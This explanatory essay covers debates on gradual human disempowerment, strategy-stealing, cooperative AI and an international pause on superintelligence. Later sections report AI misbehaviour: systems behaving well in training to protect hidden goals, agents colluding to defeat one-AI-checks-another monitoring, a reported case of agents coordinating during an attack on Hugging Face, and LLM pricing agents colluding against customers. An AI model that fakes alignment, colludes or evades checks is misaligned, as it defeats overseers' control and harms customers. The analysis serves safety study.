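Christiano's more general reason for optimism takes its name from a proof in game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt a player, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a similar claim, that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with comparable resources could do too, and they could decide later how to use that influence. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people form 99 groups, each as large and effective as the AI, they should end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano later applied the same reasoning to the companies in the Production Web.

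Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a strategy they didn't understand. An AI that defers to its user has to accept the user's mistakes, which an unaligned rival can exploit. Christiano answered that the user only needs to want something like making money and staying in control of the company and its profits, and the AI can work out which resources would help. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described safe systems as following much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment. Christiano replied that those systems were meant for one step in training a more capable one, and that "preferences" meant what users would want on reflection. His answer makes the assumption easier to defend but demands more from alignment, because the AI has to judge correctly what its user would want after thinking it through.

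Some strategies don't work at a smaller scale. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of a vote on how to use the resources of space. A party with 1% of the votes loses the election, even though someone with 1% of the world's wealth can buy 1% of a market.

Copying a strategy also protects only a group's share, and the total may shrink, as when factories drain a lake they all need. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who finds the assumption broadly plausible, described a more extreme case, in which industry running on fusion power could release enough heat to boil the oceans soon after very powerful AI arrives, and anyone who held back might fall behind. He expected people to coordinate against this, and thought protecting them would take few resources in any case. But one of his suggestions was to turn them into emulated minds that run on computers,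 which many people wouldn't regard as protection.

Another gap Christiano acknowledged is that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, even if they had the technology to align it. That AI's values would then have more influence over the future. Critch's argument is about people who make a similar choice on behalf of a company or a country.

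### A subculture that cares only about growth

Critch imagined two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture emerges in A that prefers efficient business to those values. It spreads so subtly that the leaders of A and B never meet to regulate it. It makes A more productive, for instance by building fully automated companies like those in the Production Web, until A starts to threaten B. By then A's leaders have too little power to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one develop. Eventually even the members of these subcultures lose control, perhaps willingly.

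Critch wrote that the subculture's technology is aligned with its members, but that the members are misaligned with humanity's survival. The story is therefore a better test of one-to-one alignment than the original Production Web, in which the companies failed their own shareholders.

Critch said each advantage would be too small to attract regulators, but that together they would not be tiny. If the subculture starts with 1% of an economy and grows 2% a year faster than the rest, it takes about 230 years to reach half. At 50% a year faster, it takes about 11 years, but leaders would surely notice. Small advantages can therefore escape attention and still matter within a few decades only if the whole economy speeds up or other people copy the subculture.

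Critch argued that when members of culture B want more influence, the easiest way will often be to imitate culture A's growth-minded subculture or invest in it. Christiano asked why that subculture was better at gaining influence in the first place, since otherwise there would be no reason to copy it. People who value human flourishing can also save and invest. If they buy shares in a growth-minded company, they still own part of the proceeds, as long as the company serves its shareholders.

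Critch's answer drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values can coordinate more easily than groups whose members want different things. Suppose a mine depends on the only railway in the area. The railway charges more than it costs to carry the ore, so the mine sends less than would be best for the two businesses together. If both cared only about their combined output, the railway would charge no more than its costs. They could also share tracks and inventions without bargaining over who should pay. Wei Dai thought AI might make this advantage more important, because people could design systems to have identical values.

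Christiano didn't see how this applied to companies competing for profit. He imagined a widget industry in the United States and another in China. Critch's story required the two industries to cooperate better than the two countries did, perhaps by sharing what they knew about making widgets. But an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms for free would do worse than one that sold them, and selling them would also be better for the United States. Competition would therefore remove the firms that Critch's story depended on.

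Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, but two companies that care about people could make the same agreement. His argument therefore also depends on his earlier point that simple aims are easier to agree on than complicated ones. A contract for 10,000 tonnes of steel is easy to write and enforce, whereas a contract to preserve good relationships between parents and children would be almost impossible. This could give growth-minded groups some advantage in bargaining. Neither Critch nor Christiano estimated its size, and the dispute depends on whether it outweighs people's initial advantage of owning nearly everything.

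### When institutions no longer need people

Four years later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a broader argument that doesn't need a subculture with unusual values. It can be set out in six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they couldn't prosper without human participation.
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
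3. Institutions will then be able to grow without people doing well. Decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will lose their places to those who don't.
4. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people, for instance, can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion.
5. People will fail to coordinate against this while they still can.
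6. Aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human control could be permanent and might lead to extinction, since keeping people well takes substantial resources. They propose ways to slow the process but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and finds all the known options horrible.

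The evidence for the first premise comes partly from countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that depends on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably willing to pay, whereas one that sells oil needs them much less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments that depend on revenue from AI would likewise lose their incentive to serve citizens. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has used oil money to pay for jobs, subsidies and public services. The Gulf states are better evidence for a different claim, that a government can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say in how they are governed.

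Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that a government's need for its people is only part of what makes it serve them, and that institutions can last after that need weakens. It also supports the paper's recommendation to tax AI before governments come to depend on it, because voters still have the power to insist on the tax. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work and to staff its police and army, and no oil state has shown what happens when a government needs people for almost nothing.

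On the third premise, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an institution might remove people without any hostility towards them. AI systems direct resources to whatever is attracting most attention, and human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison. The institution cuts back on deliberation, people get out of practice, and eventually they can no longer challenge the systems' decisions. Each step is plausible. Somebody who hasn't checked a budget for ten years, for example, will probably be bad at it. But the last step is less plausible if the systems are aligned, because a person who can't check a budget could ask her own AI to check it.

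*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why those checks might fail together. Voters control a government by limiting what it can do and still stay in office, but the government can weaken that control by restricting speech. Businesses also depend on a few AI suppliers. The paper cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs, so a fault at one could affect many companies at once. If voters, shareholders and officials all get advice from the same three companies, they are less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

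### Why owners might keep control

Davidson's main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people will still own capital. Their wages may disappear, but their income from capital won't, and aligned AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people. Even if AI systems are paid, making more of them is cheap, so competition could push their wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. Human owners would also be the customers for the culture AI produced, and Davidson expects people to copy those whose choices visibly made them flourish.

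Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He asked how people would become poorer if they own and operate all the AI. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) would extend such ownership by tying AI agents to corporations with human owners. In response to the objection that this would speed up disempowerment, it argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It concedes that an owner might find it profitable to let an AI spend some of the company's assets on the AI's own goals. This should be a minor problem with aligned systems, because they wouldn't need that incentive to do good work.

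Kulveit thought that while technology was transforming the economy, it would be hard for everyone to keep their share through index funds, which hold shares in the companies on a stock market list. A company may do much of its growing before it sells shares to the public, and until then an ordinary index fund can own it only indirectly, through listed companies that have invested in it. Someone who owns shares in every listed company can therefore still miss much of the growth.

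Ownership also depends on other people respecting it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the resources that keep one person alive might be enough to simulate millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally superior. People might then think it irresponsible to spend so much on a "legacy human". This is a stronger objection than the one that people may have too little saved, because it gives a reason for taking their savings away. But owners would lose their property only if the people and institutions with power over it adopted this view against their own interests.

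### Whom the systems serve

Greenblatt argued that solving one-to-one alignment at little cost would remove the existential risk. Like Shulman, he expected people to heed their systems' warnings, including warnings that a way of running a company or government would leave them powerless. He thought shareholders, directors and officials were too shrewd to hand an organisation to an AI that served its mission statement instead of them. In his view, they could let AI make every decision and lose nothing if they kept the right to spend the profits. Duvenaud has accepted part of this argument. He credits Greenblatt and others with the point that systems aligned with one person or organisation would at some stage start working on the problem for their principals.

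Kulveit replied that Greenblatt had overestimated how much control individuals have even today. Prime ministers and chief executives get money and status from the institutions they lead, but they largely have to serve those institutions' needs. If a ministry trains an AI to protect the ministry, the AI may be aligned with its principal and still work against the minister. Critch and Krueger had allowed an institution to count as a single stakeholder without saying when it should. This matters because, if an institution can be a principal, perfect one-to-one alignment may make AI serve the institution more faithfully without making the institution serve people any better.

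In an example from one of the paper's authors, a government adopts a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want its written principles to favour world peace and others want them to favour the country's own interests, so the principles become a confused mixture of both. The AI is obedient throughout but has no single person to obey. Factions keep editing its principles until it mostly promotes the growth of one power structure, and everybody else permanently loses influence.

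Another defender of the argument described two teams of people and AI. Both ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, but only team B insists that its humans stay in charge. Only the more powerful team then survives, so team A wins and its humans are no longer in power. This seems to contradict Christiano's example, in which caring about people is only a slight disadvantage, but the two examples differ mainly in what happens to the loser. Suppose team B's condition makes it 1% less powerful. If each team's share is proportional to its power, B still gets 49.7% of the total, but if only the stronger team survives, B gets nothing. Markets usually work more like the first case, while wars can work like the second, which fits Christiano's view that conflict is the more serious danger.

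Greenblatt also assumes that people want to know where they are heading. One participant pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have told him not to impose them. An aligned AI might have made no more difference than the economists. Christiano tends to treat an owner's death as evidence that the owner's AI was misaligned. But an AI can faithfully respect its owner's wish not to examine a cherished belief, and that belief may then ruin the owner.

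Davidson tried to make the strongest case that competition could disempower humans even if technical alignment is solved. In his scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. Governments want systems that justify competing, and eventually even the companies' own staff have no truthful system to consult. The few people who still want the truth can protect their own wealth but can't outvote everyone else. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but doubted that the incentives against honesty would be strong enough to suppress every warning. He guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment was about a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power among people.

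He also thought a gradual process would leave time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), another critique, points out that such scenarios make a related assumption that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to interrupt it, and they could do so before they lost the ability. The pauses of 2026 show that companies can stop for weeks after an accident, but they are weaker evidence about a process that makes most people richer at first and never causes an obvious accident.

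### What would have to be true

For everyone to lose control although each AI system serves its principal well, several conditions would probably have to hold together:

- Looking after people is expensive, or competitors can destroy or take over a rival that falls slightly behind. Otherwise people who care about more than growth keep much of their share for centuries at ordinary growth rates.
- The principals are institutions that no longer answer to anyone in particular, or people who have stopped caring whether humans keep control. If they are ordinary shareholders and officials, their systems will be working to keep them in charge.
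- The people who could still change course don't ask for a warning, don't believe it, or can't reach an agreement that others will keep.
- By the time they change their minds, they no longer have the property, votes or force to act on it.

For the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies to lose power, all of this would have to happen to them even though they had excellent advice and strong reasons to use it. Davidson rightly finds that hard to imagine without misalignment or war.

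Most people are in a weaker position. In Christiano's calculation, people keep whatever share of the world's wealth they start with, and for someone with no savings that share is zero. When wages disappear, she has to rely on taxes paid by others, and therefore on a government that may no longer need her work. Even a perfectly loyal AI can't give her a vote that counts or a claim on anyone else's income. Much less has to go wrong for this form of the risk to occur, because the owners can keep control of their systems and simply stop sharing what the systems produce.

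## Whether aligned systems could work out cooperation for themselves

A race between governments and a gradual loss of human control would both be less likely if rivals could make agreements and trust each other to keep them. Cooperative AI research tries to make this easier. But Kosoy and Shulman doubted that people need to do much of this research, because principals can ask their AI systems to do it once the systems are aligned with them and clever enough.

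Kosoy put this argument to Critch in 2021. As she understood his case, the alignment tax means that competition either puts uncooperative systems out of business or makes them more capable and less aligned. She replied that cooperative systems could avoid this by making deals to stay aligned. They could also strike profitable bargains that other systems couldn't, so companies would want them as soon as researchers knew how to build them. Regulators would then only have to deal with the few companies that irrationally refused to use them.

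Kosoy thought the case for human work on cooperative AI had merit, but she suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to the first aligned system, even if that system was uncooperative itself. It would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same. She called this idea plausible and said it definitely needed more research. Shulman was similarly sceptical of human work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, because aligned systems could do it once they were smart.

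In a reply to Christiano, Critch argues that AI systems need cooperative structure from the start. He wants them to fit into society as well as serve their users, so that outsiders can see how a system works and tell whether it is beneficial and fair. He accepts that an extremely well-aligned system might rebuild itself in this form as soon as it determined that its user would benefit. But he would rather not release incompatible systems and hope they change, because in the meantime people would fight over what the systems were doing and rivals would be under more pressure to compete. He thinks that building compatible systems from the outset is necessary to bring existential risk below 3% or 1%.

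Both sides can agree that a capable enough aligned system would be good at research on cooperation, but they disagree about how much could go wrong before it finished that research. The risk in that period depends partly on how badly loyal systems cooperate without the research.

### Two loyal agents in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two hotels share a beach, and each has a perfectly loyal AI agent that decides whether to pay for cleaning it. Paying costs a hotel 3 a season. Each payment makes the beach cleaner, which is worth 2 to each hotel. The table shows hotel A's gain, followed by hotel B's.

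| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A doesn't pay | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if its agent doesn't pay. The same is true for B, so neither agent pays and both hotels get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had paid. Making the agents more loyal to their hotels would not help, because loyalty is why they refuse to pay.

If the hotels face this choice every season, the agents can do better. Suppose each pays until the other fails to, and then never pays again. An agent that always pays earns 1 a season, while one that cheats earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of another season is always at least 50%. But a surprise attack or a race to build superintelligence may happen only once, so the fear of losing future cooperation is a weaker deterrent.

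Conditional commitments can work even in a single round. Each agent commits to pay if and only if it can verify that the other has made the same commitment. This might be easier for software than for people, because one program can read another. The simplest version pays only if the other program is identical to itself. If both hotels use it, both pay, and a hotel that secretly changes its program gets 0 instead of 1.

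This version is brittle because two programs that differ by a comma wouldn't cooperate, even if the comma made no difference to what they did. A program could instead simulate its counterpart and copy the result, but then each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on cooperation between AI systems, solved this by having each program cooperate without simulating the other in a small, random share of cases, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

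Kosoy's point about small chances can be checked with the same numbers. Let *p* be the chance that B's agent has really bound itself. Suppose A's inspection always recognises a real commitment, but a rival without one will fake it and fool the inspection with probability *f*. If A's agent adopts the conditional commitment, it gains 1 when B's commitment is real and loses 1 when a fake fools it. Adopting it is therefore worthwhile if

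*p* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

With a perfect inspection, any *p* above zero is enough, as Kosoy claimed. If fakes succeed 1% of the time, *p* only has to be about 1%. But a government that disarms because of a fake promise loses much more than it would by cleaning a beach. If the loss from being fooled is 100 times the gain from cooperation, the same inspection is good enough only if *p* is above 50%.

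Inspection is much harder for today's AI than for a short program. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them whether the model will keep a promise. Even if someone could, the owner might swap the model after the inspection. Kosoy's incentive is therefore real, but it will become strong only after good progress on interpretability and on ways to prove which model is running.

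### A bargain that fails although both sides would gain

Cooperation can also fail in situations that aren't prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of seabed. If they go to war, the winner takes all of it, and the fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each country has a loyal AI agent that tries to get it the best result.

- A's agent thinks A would win with probability 0.9. It expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it demands at least 0.8 of the prize.
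- B's agent thinks A would win with probability 0.6. It expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war, so it concedes at most 0.7.

No division satisfies both agents, so the countries fight. If the true probability is 0.75, A can expect 0.65 and B 0.15, and together they lose 0.2 by fighting. Any agreement that gave A between 0.65 and 0.85 would have been better for both. In general, a deal exists only if the two estimates of A's chances differ by no more than the total loss from fighting. Here they differ by 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 lost.

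Better forecasting would narrow the gap if both agents had the same information, but often they don't, and they may have good reasons not to share it. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning because it has found a weakness in B's defences. If A reveals the weakness, B will repair it and A's chance will fall to 70%. B would then concede at most 0.8, which is what A already expects from fighting, and it would probably settle for less. So A's agent keeps the weakness secret. If it announced only that A would win 90% of the time, B couldn't trust the claim, because a loyal agent would also say this when bluffing, even if it were completely honest with its own principal.

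An inspector that both countries trusted could solve this problem, much like the secure intermediary that Forethought proposed. It would examine A's evidence and tell B only that the 90% figure was right. B would then concede up to the whole prize rather than fight, and the two might settle on a 0.9 share for A, which would leave each 0.1 better off than after a war.

Even if two agents agree on each side's odds of winning a war, they still have to agree on how to divide what they would save by avoiding it. Suppose both accept that A has a 0.75 chance of winning, and that any share for A between 0.65 and 0.85 would be better for both sides than war. A's agent irrevocably commits to taking no less than 0.8, hoping that B will give in. At the same moment, B's agent irrevocably commits to conceding no more than 0.7. Either commitment would have been a clever move if the other side hadn't made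 one, but together they cause a war, even though both agents are loyal and well informed.

### When research on AI conflict makes a difference

In 2022 Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni asked when technical work on conflict would achieve something that work on alignment and capability would not. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* introduces their answer (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work). They focus on conflict that none of the systems' principals would approve of after careful reflection, because better AI design can't stop leaders who knowingly order an unjustified war.

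The work can help only if AGIs would sometimes fight wars that destroy things people value. This requires at least one of the following:

- Fighting isn't costly by the systems' own standards, so there is no outcome that all of them prefer to it. A system that enjoys its rival's losses might be like this.
- Capability isn't sufficient. Systems that are able to fight a war that harms them all are not necessarily able to avoid it.

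It must also be true that conflict research would add something to alignment research, which again requires at least one of two claims:

- Intent alignment isn't sufficient. Aligned systems, with the skills that they would probably have by then, would still get into some conflicts that their principals don't want.
- Intent alignment isn't necessary. Even if alignment fails, people can still make the systems less prone to conflict.

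These are necessary conditions, so meeting them doesn't prove that conflict research is the best use of anyone's time. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the real disagreement to be about quantities, such as how likely each kind of conflict is and how well each remedy works, but it doesn't estimate them.

If alignment succeeds, an unwanted conflict can happen only if the systems lack some skill at cooperating or misunderstand what their principals want, and asking the principals also fails to prevent it. An aligned system would normally ask before doing anything irreversible, so Clifton and his co-authors looked for cases in which asking comes too late or doesn't help.

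Early choices could lock in bad bargaining. Early in a race, a government may leave out the features that would let its systems disclose information safely or make conditional commitments, for fear that a rival would exploit those features. If it builds its forces around these systems, it may be unable to add the features later. A system might also bind itself to a demand before anyone has thought it through. A commitment influences a rival only if the system can't easily take it back, so a later, wiser version may be stuck with it.

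In another case, the AI gradually changes its principal's mind without meaning to. A president who discusses every negotiation with an AI advisor might come to see any compromise as a defeat. When the advisor asks whether to risk war, he says yes, although that answer would have horrified him when he first started using the advisor. Clifton and his co-authors count such a conflict as unwanted because they judge it by what the principal would have endorsed, on reflection, at the time of deployment.

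Finally, an earlier catastrophe may leave nobody able to stop the systems. The systems might then act on a mistaken idea of how much destruction their principals would accept rather than give in, or of how their principals wanted them to think about such choices.

The early commitment is the most serious of these cases for Kosoy's argument, because it can happen before an aligned system has had time to design anything better. In the seabed dispute, the first country to commit can take most of what peace saves, so a loyal agent has a reason to commit quickly rather than advise its principal to keep every option open. That advice is sensible when nobody gains by committing first.

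The claim that alignment isn't necessary rests mainly on the case of spite. If trainers repeatedly keep whichever of two AI systems scores higher, a system can win by improving its own score or by lowering the other's. If it comes to care about the difference between the scores, it will prefer 2 points for itself and 0 for its rival to 5 points each. Trainers can remove the incentive to lower a rival's score by not making the systems compete for reward, even if they can't tell what goals the systems will end up with.

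Changing a system's rewards to change its goals only works early in training. It may stop working once the system understands that it is in training and behaves well to protect its real goals. Kosoy and Shulman's argument doesn't apply to this research, because nobody could delegate it to aligned systems if alignment had failed.

### What cooperative AI research consists of

The field took its name and much of its programme from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. They divided the subject into four abilities:

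- Understanding: working out what others want, believe and are likely to do.
- Communication: sharing information, including with parties who have a reason to lie.
- Commitment: making promises and threats that others can believe.
- Institutions: creating the rules, norms and enforcement that make cooperation worthwhile.

The beach was mainly a commitment problem, and the seabed dispute added a communication problem. Cooperative AI research takes agents' preferences as given and tries to help them reach results that all of them prefer. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, it doesn't try to make agents kinder, although it could help a selfish principal prove that its AI was kind.

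*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ways groups of agents fail. The research directions in the table come from that paper, while the examples are illustrations.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Research directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two self-driving cars swerve to the same side to avoid each other | Shared conventions, communication, predicting other agents |
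| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | The war over the seabed | Building trust, agents that reward one another for cooperating, norms for choosing between deals |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Two shops' pricing agents keep prices high | Detecting and reducing collusion, testing whether it defeats safety measures |

They argue that aligning each AI with its own principal is not sufficient to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Diverging interests alone wouldn't be enough for a war, though, since the two countries could have divided the seabed peacefully. The private information and rival commitments caused the trouble, and both belong to the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list. The other five are less about bargaining:

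- small changes that spread through a network of agents;
- training or competition that favours undesirable behaviour;
- feedback between agents that adapt to one another;
- goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack;
- new opportunities for attackers.

They also complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to deal with one another. A model that passes every test on its own may still do badly when other agents adapt to it.

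### Whether more capable models cooperate better

The case for delegation would be stronger if each generation of models cooperated better than the last without special training. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this is unlikely. They call current AI development solipsistic because it trains and tests models against a world that doesn't respond to them. In the real world, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to whatever a model does, so the patterns it learned to exploit can stop holding.

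They imagine an evening in San Francisco when three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the false demand. Although every system has done its own job well, restaurants that are fully booked on paper are half empty, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

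A cleverer system might predict how the others would react and avoid the mess. Trivedi and colleagues reply that no past data could show what happens after the system itself arrives. People may also change their behaviour because they know someone is predicting it, and the number of possible combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a good argument against working out everyone's response in advance, but it is much weaker against a system that can negotiate, for example by ringing the restaurants and proposing a deposit for every booking, because such a system doesn't have to predict every move its rivals might make.

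Experiments give some support to their doubts. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University, reports one in which each model could either keep 100 points or put them all into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the players. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of cases. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed in only 20%. When the experimenters asked GPT-4o to think through five or six steps before choosing, its contributions fell by nearly half.

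In a group of four, 100 points put into the pool become 200, but the contributor gets back only 50. An agent that is loyal to one player and plays a single round should therefore keep the points, so o1 served its principal better than GPT-4o did. As with the beach, better reasoning alone leads a loyal agent away from cooperation. But the models had no way to bind themselves to cooperate, so the game couldn't show whether o1 would have been better at finding and using one.

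Repeated games give mixed results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested models in a similar game over many rounds, in which they could spend their own points to reward or punish others. The o1 models struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary language models kept cooperation high throughout. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested groups of agents sharing resources they could easily exhaust, such as a lake full of fish. Only the most powerful models sustained the resource, and the best of them did so in less than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other also helped.

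Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner came closest to testing conditional commitments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Their models played by writing programs that could read each other's code. The models wrote some programs that cooperated and others designed to deceive. Models can therefore find the right kind of solution without anyone designing it, but they can also find ways to abuse it.

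All three of the experiments on sharing date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones they tested. But newer models don't seem to be reliably conciliatory, since none of those in Payne's nuclear-crisis games ever made a concession. Training models to succeed in competition doesn't reliably help either, since it led to misleading sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment. Running the same sharing games on a series of models from one developer, with and without a way to make binding promises, would be a much better test of the delegation argument. If newer models cooperated more only when they could make such promises, their cooperation would depend partly on capability and partly on the human institutions that make promises binding.

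Systems might also learn to cooperate through competition, if those that refuse are punished. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this requires repeated dealings with identifiable partners, reputations, punishments, and enough time for them to take effect before the damage is done. AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and an owner can retrain an agent with a bad reputation or redeploy it through a shell company. In the beach example, this is like lowering the chance of another season below 50%. People could address this by requiring agents to carry a lasting identity, but competition wouldn't necessarily produce that requirement.

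### When systems cooperate against people

Better cooperation between AI systems may harm people who are not part of the agreement. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer studied an example in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had two GPT-4 agents set the prices of competing firms for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and write notes to themselves, but they couldn't talk to each other, and nobody told them to collude. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. A seemingly harmless change in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on how far prices rose above that level. Their notes suggested that they held off cutting prices partly to avoid a price war.

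Trivedi and colleagues cite a related 2025 experiment by Lin and others in which language-model agents that sold several products divided the market between them. Such agents are not misaligned with their owners, who make more money. From the firms' point of view, they have escaped a prisoner's dilemma, but they have done so at their customers' expense. The same ability to cooperate that helps two military systems avoid a war can also help two firms overcharge. More one-to-one alignment won't help the customers, because the agents are already serving their owners' interests.

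Systems can also cooperate against their own principals. Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion could defeat safety schemes in which one AI checks another's work. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated and acted together during the attack on Hugging Face. Such collusion is a failure of one-to-one alignment, because at least one system has stopped doing the job its principal gave it.

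A checker can fail in the same way without any collusion. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For a question with three wrong options, choosing among them at random would produce a match 33% of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. A company that uses one leading model to check another may therefore mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

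Similarity can also help agents cooperate. If both hotels use copies of the same model, each copy might reason that the other will make the same choice, so either both will pay or neither will. Since both paying is the better outcome, each would choose to pay. The copies could reach this conclusion without communicating, which would be useful in the beach example but worrying if one copy were supposed to check the other.

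These dangers don't justify avoiding all research on cooperation. The pricing agents colluded without any special training, so collusion will probably appear whether or not anyone studies it. But some research would add to the danger. A tool that let two systems verify each other's secret promises would help a cartel as much as a peace treaty. If the tool worked only for promises published in a form people can read, it would help the treaty much more than the cartel, because customers and competition authorities could read them too. Researchers can also test whether a method that helps agents reach agreements makes them more likely to overcharge customers or protect each other from inspection. The Center on Long-Term Risk names collusion at people's expense as a possible downside of its own proposals and says an overall assessment should include it, but leaves that assessment to others.

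### What can wait for aligned systems

Clifton and his co-authors largely accept the delegation argument for research that can wait. If aligned assistants can do research ten times as fast as people, a year of human work now saves the assistants only about five weeks. If they are 100 times as fast, it saves them less than four days. People should therefore set aside questions that can wait and think about how to use aligned assistants to prevent conflict.

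One product of that work would be a manual for the people who oversee the first aligned systems. It would explain how to keep a system from making rash commitments or distorting its principal's judgement while it helps with a negotiation. The overseers may need this advice before they ask an AI about bargaining. Clifton and his co-authors suggest that there may be some subjects, such as what distant superintelligences might do, that an early system shouldn't reason about at all. Researchers also can't put off measuring how current models behave in disputes and practising how to train them to cooperate, because both will show whether an assistant's later advice deserves trust.

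Delegation is also harder when the principals are rivals. If the American government asks its loyal AI to design a fair way to settle disputes with China, the design may well favour America, and China will suspect that it does even if it doesn't. The two governments could instead ask their systems to design one together. *AI 2027* describes a similar scenario, in which American and Chinese systems create a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty. But the two sides would have to bargain over the design and check that nobody had hidden a back door in it. They would therefore need an inspection method they trusted before the new system could provide a better one.

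Critch is therefore right that some cooperative structure has to come first, though it may not have to be much. Two governments that can inspect each other's systems, and have kept those systems from making irrevocable commitments, could leave most of the remaining research to AI. Governments that can do neither may be unable to accept each other's proposals, even if their systems are loyal and highly capable.

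## What governance can do that alignment cannot

Better alignment methods don't let two governments inspect each other's AI systems without negotiated terms, or let a careful company force its competitors to be careful. People who want more governance make three separate arguments: it can give researchers more time to solve alignment, it can bind every competitor at once, and it can settle whom AI systems serve once they reliably serve someone. A person can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, extra time matters most if alignment turns out to be hard, while whom the systems serve matters most if alignment turns out to be easy.

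### Buying time

One detailed plan for buying time comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. Its technical governance team thinks developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to go on, which could take decades. The main terms are:

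- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs the coalition's approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
- The coalition finds the AI chips that already exist, tracks new ones as they are made, and checks what their owners use them for. Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
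- Members ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
- An executive council governs the agreement, at first with only the United States and China on it, and each can do its own checking. Other countries join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.

People could keep using today's AI, but the proposed training limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much computation to train its R1 model. California's SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit.

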